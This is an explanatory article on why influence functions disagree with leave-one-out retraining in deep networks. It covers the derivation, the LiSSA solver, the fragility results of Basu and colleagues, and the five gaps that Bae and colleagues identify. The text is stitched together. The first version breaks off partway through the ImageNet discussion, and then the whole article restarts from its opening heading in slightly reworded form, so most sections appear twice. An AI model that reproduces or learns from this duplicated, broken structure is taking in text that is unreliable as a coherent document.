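# Why influence functions fail to predict retraining in deep networks: Bae et al. (2022) and the proximal Bregman response function

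## Influence functions and their reported failure in deep networks

Training-data attribution means estimating how much individual training examples contributed to a machine-learning model's behaviour. One of its main tools is the influence function, a formula from the robust statistics of the 1970s that approximates how a trained model would change if one training example carried slightly more or less weight. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the formula into modern machine learning. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, reported that its predictions for deep networks often differ from the results of removing the example and retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced this disagreement to five sources and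 argued that the formula approximates a different quantity, which they named the proximal Bregman response function.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, list several practical uses for attribution, including debugging, curating training data, and crediting or paying data owners. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, add a safety motive, since knowing which examples contributed most to a behaviour is evidence about the risks a model poses. The direct method is leave-one-out retraining, which means training again without one example and comparing the result with the original model. This takes one training run per example, so a dataset of 55,000 handwritten digits requires 55,000 runs, and the method is infeasible for a large language model.

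### Deriving the estimate

Let L(z, θ) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on an example z. Training on N examples minimises the average loss J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ), and θ⋆ denotes the parameters at the minimum. To study one example z, subtract a little of its weight:

Q(θ, ε) = J(θ) − ε L(z, θ)

This is the original objective when ε = 0, and when ε = 1/N the example's term cancels, leaving the loss on the other N − 1 examples up to a constant factor. The response function r(ε) gives the parameters that minimize the objective for each ε, so r(0) = θ⋆ and r(1/N) gives the parameters that leave-one-out retraining would produce.

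For most models r has no closed form, but its slope at ε = 0 is within reach. The gradient vanishes at a minimum, so for every ε near zero

∇J(r(ε)) − ε ∇L(z, r(ε)) = 0

The implicit function theorem guarantees that this equation defines a smooth curve r(ε) passing through θ⋆, provided that the Hessian H = ∇²J(θ⋆) has an inverse. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it describes the loss's curvature. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε and then setting ε = 0 gives

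H r′(0) − ∇L(z, θ⋆) = 0, and so r′(0) = H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ⋆)

The influence estimate follows the tangent to the curve instead of the curve itself:

r(ε) ≈ θ⋆ + H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ⋆) ε, with ε = 1/N for removal

Koh and Liang add weight where this derivation subtracts it, which is why their version carries a minus sign.

Usually the interest is in some prediction and not in the parameters. By the chain rule, removing z changes the loss on a test example by approximately

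(1/N) ∇L(z_test, θ⋆)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ⋆)

A positive value means that removing the example would raise the test loss, so the example was helping. The inverse Hessian measures what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. If the loss on those points is nearly flat in some direction, a small push moves the parameters a long way in that direction.

A model with a single weight shows how the influence estimate differs from retraining. The model outputs θ for every input, the loss is ½(θ − t)², and the 100 training targets t have mean 1, so θ⋆ = 1 and H = 1. An example with target 3 has gradient θ⋆ − 3 = −2, so the influence estimate of the weight after removing it is 1 + (−2)/100 = 0.98. Retraining gives the mean of the remaining targets, 97/99 ≈ 0.9798. The full response function is r(ε) = 1 − 2ε/(1 − ε), and the estimate leaves out the factor 1/(1 − ε). On a test example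 with target 2, the influence formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.0200, and it rises by 0.0204.

This toy model meets every condition the derivation needs. It has a unique optimum, without which r(ε) is not well defined and the result of retraining can depend on its starting point. Training has converged, so the gradient of J at θ⋆ is zero, and the Hessian is invertible. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights also meets these conditions, because its objective is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Neural networks usually do not. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the loss surfaces of neural networks often have flat or downward-curving directions, and that people rarely train the networks to convergence.

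### Adapting the formula to neural networks

The formula therefore needs changes before it can be used on a network. The simplest is damping, which adds a positive constant λ to the diagonal of the Hessian. This raises every eigenvalue (the curvature along one of the matrix's principal directions) by λ, so a large enough λ makes the matrix invertible. Damping also changes the problem, because it is equivalent to adding a quadratic penalty on movement away from the trained parameters.

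Another change replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G = JᵀH_yJ. Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters (not the training loss above), and H_y is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. This treats the outputs as linear in the parameters and so drops the network's own curvature. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, G has no negative eigenvalues, and adding any positive damping makes it invertible.

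The size of the Hessian is a separate obstacle, because a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and the computation needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width. But the formula uses only the product of the inverse with a gradient, which can be approximated without computing the inverse itself. *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan, 2016) introduced LiSSA, an optimisation algorithm that approximates this product by iteration. For a number a between 0 and 2, 1/a equals 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, and this sum can be computed by starting at 1 and repeatedly replacing the current value x with 1 + (1 − a)x. With a = 0.5, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, …, approaching 2. LiSSA does the same with a damped, rescaled curvature matrix in place of a and a gradient in place of the starting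 1. Each step requires one product of the matrix with a vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient and can be estimated from a random batch of data.

The sum converges slowly when eigenvalues are small. With a = 0.01, it needs about 460 steps to come within one per cent of the answer, which is one reason damping helps. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) reports that accurate results usually require thousands of iterations. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) proves that LiSSA may not converge if the batches are too small. One run per test example is enough, because once H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ⋆) is known, the influence of each training example can be computed with a single dot product.

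### Early success

Koh and Liang first tested the method in a setting where the theory applies. They trained a logistic regression on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and compared the predicted and actual changes in a test loss for the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence. The two matched closely, and LiSSA also gave accurate results.

They then tried a convolutional network (the standard design for images) that broke the assumptions. It had 2,616 parameters and trained on a tenth of MNIST, a size they chose because repeated retraining took a lot of computation. After 500,000 steps it had still not converged and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, predicted and actual loss changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. This was encouraging, though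 it was one small network. The retraining also ran for 30,000 steps from the trained parameters (a warm start) rather than from the initial parameters (a cold start).

Some of the applications in Koh and Liang (2017) did not require influence estimates to match retraining exactly. In one, they flipped the labels of a random 10 per cent of emails in a spam dataset, then ranked the emails by their estimated influence on their own loss. Checking emails in that order repaired the dataset faster than checking them at random or by highest training loss. In another, a model of hospital readmission made errors on children because Koh and Liang had removed most of the children from its training data. The four children who remained had the largest estimated influence, each 30 to 40 times that of the next patient.

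### The case for fragility

Basu et al. (ICLR 2021) tested how far the small-network result extends, working up from tiny networks to networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs. They used warm-start retraining as the ground truth throughout and preferred to measure agreement with the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two rankings and ignores the sizes of the effects.

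Their cleanest experiments used Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each. Networks for it are small enough to compute the exact Hessian, which avoids LiSSA's errors. The correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, and 0.508 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, with a considerable drop at eight layers. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with depth, and the researchers suggested that this sharper curvature made the straight-line approximation worse. Switching from the exact inverse to LiSSA reduced accuracy only slightly more, so the solver was not the main problem on Iris.

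For larger networks, Basu and colleagues took the 40 most influential training images for a test image and compared influence estimates with the results of retraining. These are the Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs, and the networks are listed roughly from shallow to deep.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
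|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The decline with depth is clear on MNIST and milder on CIFAR-10. The benefit of weight decay is less consistent than the Iris result suggests, since three of the five networks on CIFAR-10 did better without it. Each correlation is based on one test image and 40 training images. With 40 points, chance alone produces correlations of around 0.16 in either direction, so differences between neighbouring rows mean little. On the small convolutional network, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. They were considerably lower for training images of middling influence than for the top 100.

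On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. The ImageNet experiment also included a control that I think deserves more attention than these correlations.

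## Influence functions and their reported failure in deep networks

Training-data attribution estimates how much individual training examples contributed to a machine-learning model's behaviour. One of its main tools is the influence function, a formula from 1970s robust statistics that approximates how a trained model would change if one training example carried slightly more or less weight. Koh and Liang (2017) brought the formula into modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) reported in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that its predictions for deep networks often disagree with the result of removing the example and retraining. Many people read this as a failure of the method. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, instead traced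 the disagreement to five sources and argued that the formula approximates a quantity other than the effect of retraining, which they named the proximal Bregman response function.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists several practical reasons to want attribution: debugging, curating training data, and crediting or paying the people who own the data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) adds a safety motive, because knowing which examples contributed most to a behaviour helps in understanding and reducing a model's risks. The direct method is leave-one-out retraining, which means training again without one example and comparing the result with the original model. This takes one training run per example, so a dataset of 55,000 handwritten digits needs 55,000 runs, and the method is infeasible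 for a large language model.

### Deriving the estimate

Let L(z, θ) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on an example z. Training on N examples minimises the average loss J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ), and θ⋆ denotes the parameters at the minimum. To study one example z, subtract a little of its weight:

Q(θ, ε) = J(θ) − ε L(z, θ)

This is the original objective when ε = 0. When ε = 1/N, the example's term cancels, leaving the loss on the other N − 1 examples up to a constant factor. The response function r(ε) gives the parameters that minimize this objective for each ε, so r(0) = θ⋆ and r(1/N) is what leave-one-out retraining would find.

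For most models r has no closed form, but its slope at ε = 0 is within reach. The gradient vanishes at a minimum, so for every ε near zero

∇J(r(ε)) − ε ∇L(z, r(ε)) = 0

The implicit function theorem guarantees that this equation defines a smooth curve r(ε) passing through θ⋆, provided that the Hessian H = ∇²J(θ⋆) has an inverse. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it describes the loss's curvature. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε and then setting ε = 0 gives

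H r′(0) − ∇L(z, θ⋆) = 0, and so r′(0) = H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ⋆)

The influence estimate follows the tangent to the curve instead of the curve itself:

r(ε) ≈ θ⋆ + H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ⋆) ε, with ε = 1/N for removal

Koh and Liang add weight where this derivation subtracts it, which is why their version carries a minus sign.

Usually the interest is in some prediction and not in the parameters. By the chain rule, removing z changes the loss on a test example by approximately

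(1/N) ∇L(z_test, θ⋆)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ⋆)

A positive value means that removing the example would raise the test loss. The inverse Hessian measures what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. If the loss on the rest of the data is nearly flat in some direction, a small push moves the parameters far in that direction.

A model with a single weight shows how the influence estimate differs from retraining. Suppose the model outputs θ for every input, the loss is ½(θ − t)², and the 100 training targets t have mean 1. Then θ⋆ = 1 and H = 1. If we remove an example whose target is 3, its gradient is θ⋆ − 3 = −2, so the influence estimate is 1 + (−2)/100 = 0.98. Retraining gives the mean of the remaining targets, 97/99 = 0.9798. The full response function is r(ε) = 1 − 2ε/(1 − ε), and the estimate leaves out the division by 1 − ε. On a test example with target 2, the predicted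 rise in loss is 0.0200 and the actual rise is 0.0204.

This toy model meets every condition the derivation needs. It has a unique optimum, without which r(ε) is not a well-defined function and the result of retraining can depend on its starting point. Training has converged, so the gradient of J at θ⋆ is zero, and the Hessian is invertible. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights also meets these conditions, because its objective is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Neural networks usually do not. Their loss surfaces often have flat or downward-curving directions, and people rarely train them to convergence, as Sindlinger and colleagues note.

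### Adapting the formula to neural networks

Applying the formula to a network therefore requires changes. The simplest is damping, which adds a positive constant λ to the diagonal of the Hessian. This raises every eigenvalue (the curvature along one of the matrix's principal directions) by λ, so a large enough λ makes the matrix invertible. Damping also changes the problem, because it is equivalent to adding a quadratic penalty on moving away from the trained parameters.

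Another change replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G = AᵀBA, where A holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters and B holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. This treats the outputs as linear in the parameters, which drops the network's curvature. G has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. Adding any positive damping then makes G invertible.

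The size of the Hessian is a separate obstacle. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and the time needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width. But the formula only requires the product of the inverse with a gradient. *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan, 2016) introduced LiSSA, an optimisation algorithm that approximates this product by iteration. It extends a method for computing the reciprocal of an ordinary number. For a between 0 and 2, 1/a equals 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, and one can build up this sum by starting at 1 and repeatedly replacing the current value x with 1 + (1 − a)x. With a = 0.5, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. LiSSA does the same with a damped, rescaled curvature matrix in place of a, and a gradient in place of both the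 starting value and the 1 added at each step. Each step requires one product of the matrix with a vector, which takes roughly as much computation as a gradient and can be estimated from a random batch of data.

Small eigenvalues make this slow. With a = 0.01, the sum needs about 460 steps to come within 1% of the answer, which is one reason damping helps. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) reports that accurate results usually require thousands of iterations. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) shows that LiSSA may not converge if the batches are too small. This computation is needed only once per test example. Given H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ⋆), computing the influence of each training example takes a single dot product.

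### Early success

Koh and Liang first tested the method in a setting where the theory applies. They trained a logistic regression on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and compared the predicted and actual changes in a test loss for the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence. The predictions closely matched the actual changes, and LiSSA did about as well as a more exact solver.

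They then tried a convolutional network (a standard design for images) that broke the assumptions. It had 2,616 parameters and trained on a tenth of MNIST, a size they chose because repeated retraining took a lot of computation. After 500,000 steps it had still not converged and its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, predicted and actual loss changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. The result was encouraging but came from one small network. The retraining also ran for 30,000 steps from the already trained parameters (a warm start) rather than from the initial parameters (a cold start).

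Some of their applications did not require the estimates to match retraining exactly. In one, they flipped the labels of a random 10 per cent of emails in a spam dataset, then ranked the emails by each one's estimated influence on its own loss. Checking emails in that order repaired the dataset faster than checking them at random or by highest training loss. In another, they removed most of the children from the training data of a hospital readmission model, which caused it to make errors on children. The estimated influence of each of the four remaining children was 30 to 40 times that of the next most influential patient.

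### The case for fragility

Basu and colleagues (ICLR 2021) tested how far the small-network result extends, from tiny networks up to networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs. They used warm-start retraining as the ground truth throughout, having found in a side check that cold starts gave similar correlations. They preferred to measure agreement with the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two rankings and ignores the sizes of the effects.

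Their cleanest experiments used Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each. Networks for it are small enough to compute the exact Hessian, which avoids LiSSA's errors. The correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, and 0.508 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation also fell with depth, dropping considerably at eight layers. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with depth, and they suggested that this sharper curvature made the straight-line approximation worse. Switching from the exact inverse to LiSSA reduced accuracy only slightly further, so the solver was not the main source of error on Iris.

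For larger networks, Basu and colleagues took the 40 most influential training images for a test image and compared the influence estimates with the results of retraining. The Spearman correlations below are for the test image with the highest loss, with the networks listed roughly from shallow to deep. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
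|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the correlations fall with depth on both datasets, though less steeply on CIFAR-10. Weight decay helps less consistently than the Iris result suggests, since three of the five networks on CIFAR-10 had higher correlations without it. Each correlation also comes from a single test image and 40 training images. With 40 points, chance routinely produces correlations of around 0.16 in either direction, so differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The correlations also varied with the test image, from 0.38 to 0.92 on the small convolutional network. Swapping the most influential training images for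 ones at the 30th percentile of influence lowered the correlations considerably.

On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both of the test images Basu and colleagues tried. As a control, they also trained the original model for two more passes through the data with nothing removed. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679, and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Their leave-one-out retraining also consisted of two more passes, so its results mixed the effect of removing an image with the effect of training for longer, which could easily be much larger. They acknowledged this, and doubted whether removing one image in 1.2 million could noticeably alter a model at all. Because the retraining results were so noisy, their low correlation with the influence estimates is weak evidence against the estimates.

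### Doubts about the yardstick

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each configuration. The largest eigenvalue again grew with width and depth, but neither had a statistically significant effect on the correlation. They attributed the difference to the lack of statistical tests in the earlier paper. Their own design may also have contributed, because they retrained only the top layer and computed influence only for its parameters. With the lower layers fixed and a standard classification loss, that problem is convex, so influence functions should work at any depth.

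On larger networks they too saw accuracy fall sharply. Only a small fully connected network on MNIST gave a significant correlation; LeNet and VGG13 did not. But they distrusted the measurement. They showed two cases with a Spearman correlation of about 0.85, but the estimates tracked the true loss changes in one and deviated badly in the other. They also plotted the test loss during retraining, which settled smoothly on Iris but fluctuated on MNIST, as if the model had left the minimum around which the formula makes its approximation.

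Epifano and colleagues also suggested that a first-order formula may lack the resolution to capture the effect of one example in a large dataset. Removing one Iris flower corresponds to ε of about 0.0067, and removing one MNIST digit to about 0.000016. This explanation seems backwards, because a first-order approximation becomes more accurate as ε shrinks. The randomness of retraining does not shrink with ε, so the error more plausibly lies in the retraining results used as ground truth. Epifano and colleagues acknowledged that they could not say exactly where or why the validation procedure fails.

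The pessimistic reading has lasted anyway. *IMU* (2025), a paper on making trained models forget particular data, summarised Basu and colleagues as showing that influence estimates are "often brittle and unreliable", while noting that later work had defended them. Bae and colleagues, who defended influence functions, also reproduced the mismatch with retraining in starker form. The Pearson correlation between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining was 0.999 for logistic regression and 0.032 for a multilayer perceptron, a plain fully connected network.

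## Five sources of the mismatch with retraining

Leave-one-out retraining and the influence estimate differ in several ways, so we can't tell from a low correlation between them which difference caused it. Basu and colleagues had named some likely causes, including the network's dependence on its starting point and the sharp curvature of deep networks, but the solver was the only one they measured separately. Bae and colleagues measured the causes separately by placing four procedures between cold-start retraining and the computed estimate. Each procedure changes one thing about the one before it.

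In the table, θ⁰ stands for the initial parameters and θˢ for the trained ones, which need not be at a minimum of the loss. D(θ) penalizes changes to the trained model's predictions on the training data, and PBRF is the proximal Bregman response function.

| Procedure | What it minimises | Starting point | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining | J(θ) − ε L(z, θ) | θ⁰ | – |
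| Warm-start retraining | J(θ) − ε L(z, θ) | θˢ | Warm-start gap |
| Proximal retraining | J(θ) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² | θˢ | Proximity gap |
| PBRF | D(θ) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² | θˢ | Non-convergence gap |
| Linearized PBRF | The PBRF objective, with straight-line outputs and a quadratic loss | θˢ | Linearization error |
| Influence estimate | The linearized objective, solved approximately by LiSSA | – | Solver error |

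Bae and colleagues call the differences between cold-start retraining and the PBRF "gaps" because each procedure in that sequence is a well-defined experiment with its own correct result. Even with unlimited computing power, a cold start and a warm start would give different parameters. The remaining two differences are errors, because the linearised formula and the solver only approximate the parameters that the PBRF defines. With enough computation, one could avoid both errors by optimising the PBRF directly.

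### The measurements

For each model, Bae and colleagues trained a base network on the full dataset for K epochs (passes through the data). They then picked 20 training examples at random and deleted them one at a time. For each deletion, they trained from θˢ for another K/2 epochs on each objective in the chain. The cold-start run began at θ⁰ and lasted K + K/2 epochs, the same total as the warm-start run. It used the base network's batch order for the first K epochs to limit random differences.

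The size of each gap or error is the distance between the output vectors of two neighbouring procedures, averaged over the training set. The deletions were random, whereas earlier tests had mostly used the examples with the largest estimated influence.

The models were logistic regressions on two small medical datasets, perceptrons with two hidden layers, an eight-layer autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input), four convolutional networks, and a two-layer transformer language model trained on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Concrete and Energy are small regression datasets, and FashionMNIST consists of images of clothing.

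| Model and dataset | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, both datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Perceptron, Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Perceptron, Energy | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
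| Perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| VGG13, MNIST | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

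The models differ in the number and kind of their outputs, so the figures can be compared within a row but not between rows. The transformer's figures are probably large partly because it has an output for every word in its vocabulary.

In every neural network, the warm-start and non-convergence gaps exceeded both the linearization error and the solver error. The proximity gap sometimes did not. For AlexNet on MNIST it was 0.001, below the solver error of 0.013. When Bae and colleagues repeated the perceptron experiments with the full Hessian instead of the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the solver error on Concrete rose to 0.017, while the proximity gap was 0.002. Their summary that all three gaps dominate is therefore right for most of the models but not all. The transformer is also a partial exception, because its linearization error was about a sixth of its smallest gap, while the errors in most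 of the other networks were negligible by comparison.

The sum of the five distances is an upper limit on the total distance between cold-start retraining and the influence estimate. The total can be smaller because one step can undo part of another. For the FashionMNIST perceptron, the warm-start gap is 2.968 and the other four distances sum to 0.800, so the total is between 2.168 and 3.768. For the transformer, the five distances sum to 158.7, and the figures don't rule out a much smaller total.

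In the other perceptron rows (Concrete, Energy and MNIST), the warm-start and non-convergence gaps are oddly close to equal. This would happen if one step largely reversed the other, but we can't tell from distances alone whether it did. The MNIST figures are also unstable, with a warm-start gap of 0.208 ± 0.732. If the second number is a standard deviation over the 20 deletions, a single deletion must account for most of the average.

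### The warm-start gap

The influence formula uses the gradient and curvature at the trained parameters, so it describes what happens near them. Warm-start retraining begins at those parameters, while cold-start retraining begins elsewhere. The starting point makes no difference if the objective is strongly convex. But a network with more parameters than training examples usually has many minima that fit the data equally well, and the one that training reaches depends on where it starts. On a quadratic loss, for example, gradient descent ends at the minimum closest to its starting point.

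A model with two weights, a and b, can show the gap between warm-start and cold-start retraining. Both weights start at 0. One training example has the loss ½(a − 1)² and the other has the loss ½(b − 1)², so training ends at (1, 1). Deleting the second example leaves a loss that does not depend on b, so every point (1, b) is a minimum. Warm-start retraining therefore begins at (1, 1) and stays there. Cold-start retraining begins at (0, 0), moves only a, and ends at (1, 0). The influence estimate is zero change, because the trained model fits the deleted example perfectly and so the example's gradient is zero.

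The estimate agrees exactly with the warm start here. But b moved away from 0 only because of the second example, and only the cold start shows this. The estimate misses it, which is a serious omission for someone who wants to know what the model learned from an example.

A penalty on large weights makes the minimum unique, but the influence estimate is still wrong in this model. Suppose we add 0.005(a² + b²) to the average loss. Training then ends with b at 0.98. After the deletion, both kinds of retraining bring b to 0 if they run to convergence. The influence estimate predicts a fall of only 0.02, because the model still fits the deleted example almost perfectly.

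*On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) studies cold and warm starts in nested training problems, where an outer loop adjusts, for example, the training data while an inner loop trains a model on it. In one example, the outer loop learns two artificial data points that stand in for a larger dataset. With cold starts, the model depends only on the points' final positions, but with warm starts it can retain traces of the positions they moved through during training, which can let it fit the original data. Similarly, a network retrained from a warm start can keep what it learned from a deleted example.

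### The proximity gap

Damping corresponds to the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² in the proximal objective. On a quadratic loss, damping multiplies the response to a deletion by a/(a + λ) in a direction with curvature a. Bae and colleagues set λ to 0.001 for every model except the transformer, where they used 0.01. With λ = 0.001, damping reduces movement by about 0.1 per cent in a direction with curvature 1 and by 91 per cent in a direction with curvature 0.0001.

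The proximal penalty mainly restrains movement along flat directions. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect on a quadratic loss, because gradient descent moves slowly along those directions. We can therefore think of the proximal objective as describing a warm-start run with a limited number of steps.

If the base network has not converged, the penalty also limits the changes that further training would make even if no example were deleted, so part of the measured proximity gap may have little to do with the deleted example. The results for AlexNet on MNIST are consistent with this, since its proximity and non-convergence gaps were both small compared with those of the other convolutional networks.

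### The non-convergence gap

If a network has not converged, further training moves the parameters whether or not anyone has deleted an example. Koh and Liang had already worked this out in an appendix to their 2017 paper. They considered one step of Newton's method, which jumps to the minimum of a local quadratic approximation to the loss. If g is the average gradient at the trained parameters, the step after deleting z is approximately

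−H⁻¹g + (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ)

The part containing g is the same no matter which example is deleted, and the rest is the influence estimate. The part containing g was not yet zero in Koh and Liang's small convolutional network, where another 500,000 steps on the full data lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12.

Bae and colleagues illustrated the problem with a partially trained classifier on two-dimensional data. When they deleted one point and retrained from a warm start, the whole decision boundary moved to fit the other points better, but the influence estimate changed the boundary only around the deleted point.

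The PBRF removes this drift by replacing the training loss with D(θ), which has its minimum at the trained parameters θˢ. With no deletion, θˢ is therefore already optimal, even if it doesn't minimize the training loss. The non-convergence gap was the largest component of the transformer's mismatch, at 61.7, though the warm-start gap was close at 57.9 ± 5.1. Bae and colleagues had trained the transformer for only 10 epochs because it began to overfit after a few.

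A more direct check was to run the warm-start retraining twice, once on the full data and once with the deletion, and take the difference, which subtracts the effect of longer training. On the four perceptron tasks, the Pearson correlation between influence estimates and retraining rose considerably.

| Dataset | Ordinary warm start | Difference of two warm starts |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 |
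| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 |

This is good evidence that drift caused much of the disagreement in these networks. Bae and colleagues call the effect of extended training a nuisance, and argue that to the extent it causes the mismatch, influence functions are more useful than retraining. I find that argument convincing for the non-convergence gap, but it does not apply to the warm-start gap. In the two-weight model, retraining measures a real effect of the deleted example.

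### Linearization and solver errors

The linearized PBRF replaces the network's outputs with straight-line approximations around θˢ and the loss with a quadratic. Its minimum is exactly the damped Gauss-Newton influence estimate:

θˢ + (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ) ε

The error from this step was at most 0.001 in every model except the transformer. These small errors don't by themselves show that the estimate is accurate, because deleting one example out of thousands should barely move the PBRF's solution away from θˢ, and an estimate that predicted no change might also come very close. Testing whether the estimate captures this small movement requires comparing its predictions for individual deletions, which Bae and colleagues did separately.

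The solver error is the difference between the exact solution of the linearized problem and LiSSA's answer. It was small, but Bae and colleagues ran LiSSA for 5,000 or 10,000 iterations on the neural networks, averaged five repeats, and tuned its scaling so that it converged. Shorter runs would presumably have a larger error.

Vicol and colleagues showed that stopping LiSSA early also biases the result, much as extra damping would. For an eigenvalue of 0.01, the true inverse is 100, but the first 100 terms of the series add up to about 63, roughly what damping of 0.006 would give. For an eigenvalue of 0.5, 100 terms give almost exactly the right answer.

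Damping also explains an apparent difference in accuracy between solvers. Koh and Liang used both LiSSA and conjugate gradients, which finds the inverse-Hessian product by minimising a quadratic function and goes through all the training data at each step. According to Bae and colleagues, the 2017 paper reported more accurate results from LiSSA, although Koh and Liang describe its advantage in the text as speed. Bae and colleagues found that the software had used different damping strengths for the two solvers, so they were working on different proximal objectives. The difference in accuracy is therefore not evidence that LiSSA is inherently better.

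### Varying the network and its training

Bae and colleagues trained a perceptron with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on a tenth of MNIST, varying one factor at a time to see what drives each component of the mismatch.

Linearization error fell as Bae et al. widened the network from 16 to 8,192 units, which agrees with earlier findings that wide networks behave more like linear models. Basu and colleagues had found that widening a network lowered the correlation between influence estimates and retraining, and had linked this to a worse linear approximation. The two experiments used different networks and measures, so they do not strictly conflict, but the drop in error makes linearization a less likely explanation for the mismatch in wide networks.

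The papers disagree more clearly about depth. Bae and colleagues varied it from 1 to 15 and found no strong relationship with the size of any component of the mismatch, whereas Basu and colleagues had seen influence estimates become less accurate as networks got deeper. Epifano and colleagues also found no significant effect of depth in their repeated Iris runs. I suspect depth matters mainly through its effect on how a network trains, but these experiments don't test this.

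Increasing training from 100 epochs up to 9,000 shrank the non-convergence gap, as expected if the gradient was approaching zero. Stronger weight decay reduced the overall discrepancy across all five components. Bae and colleagues attribute this to the objective behaving more like a strictly convex one. The result matches Basu and colleagues' finding that weight decay improves agreement with retraining.

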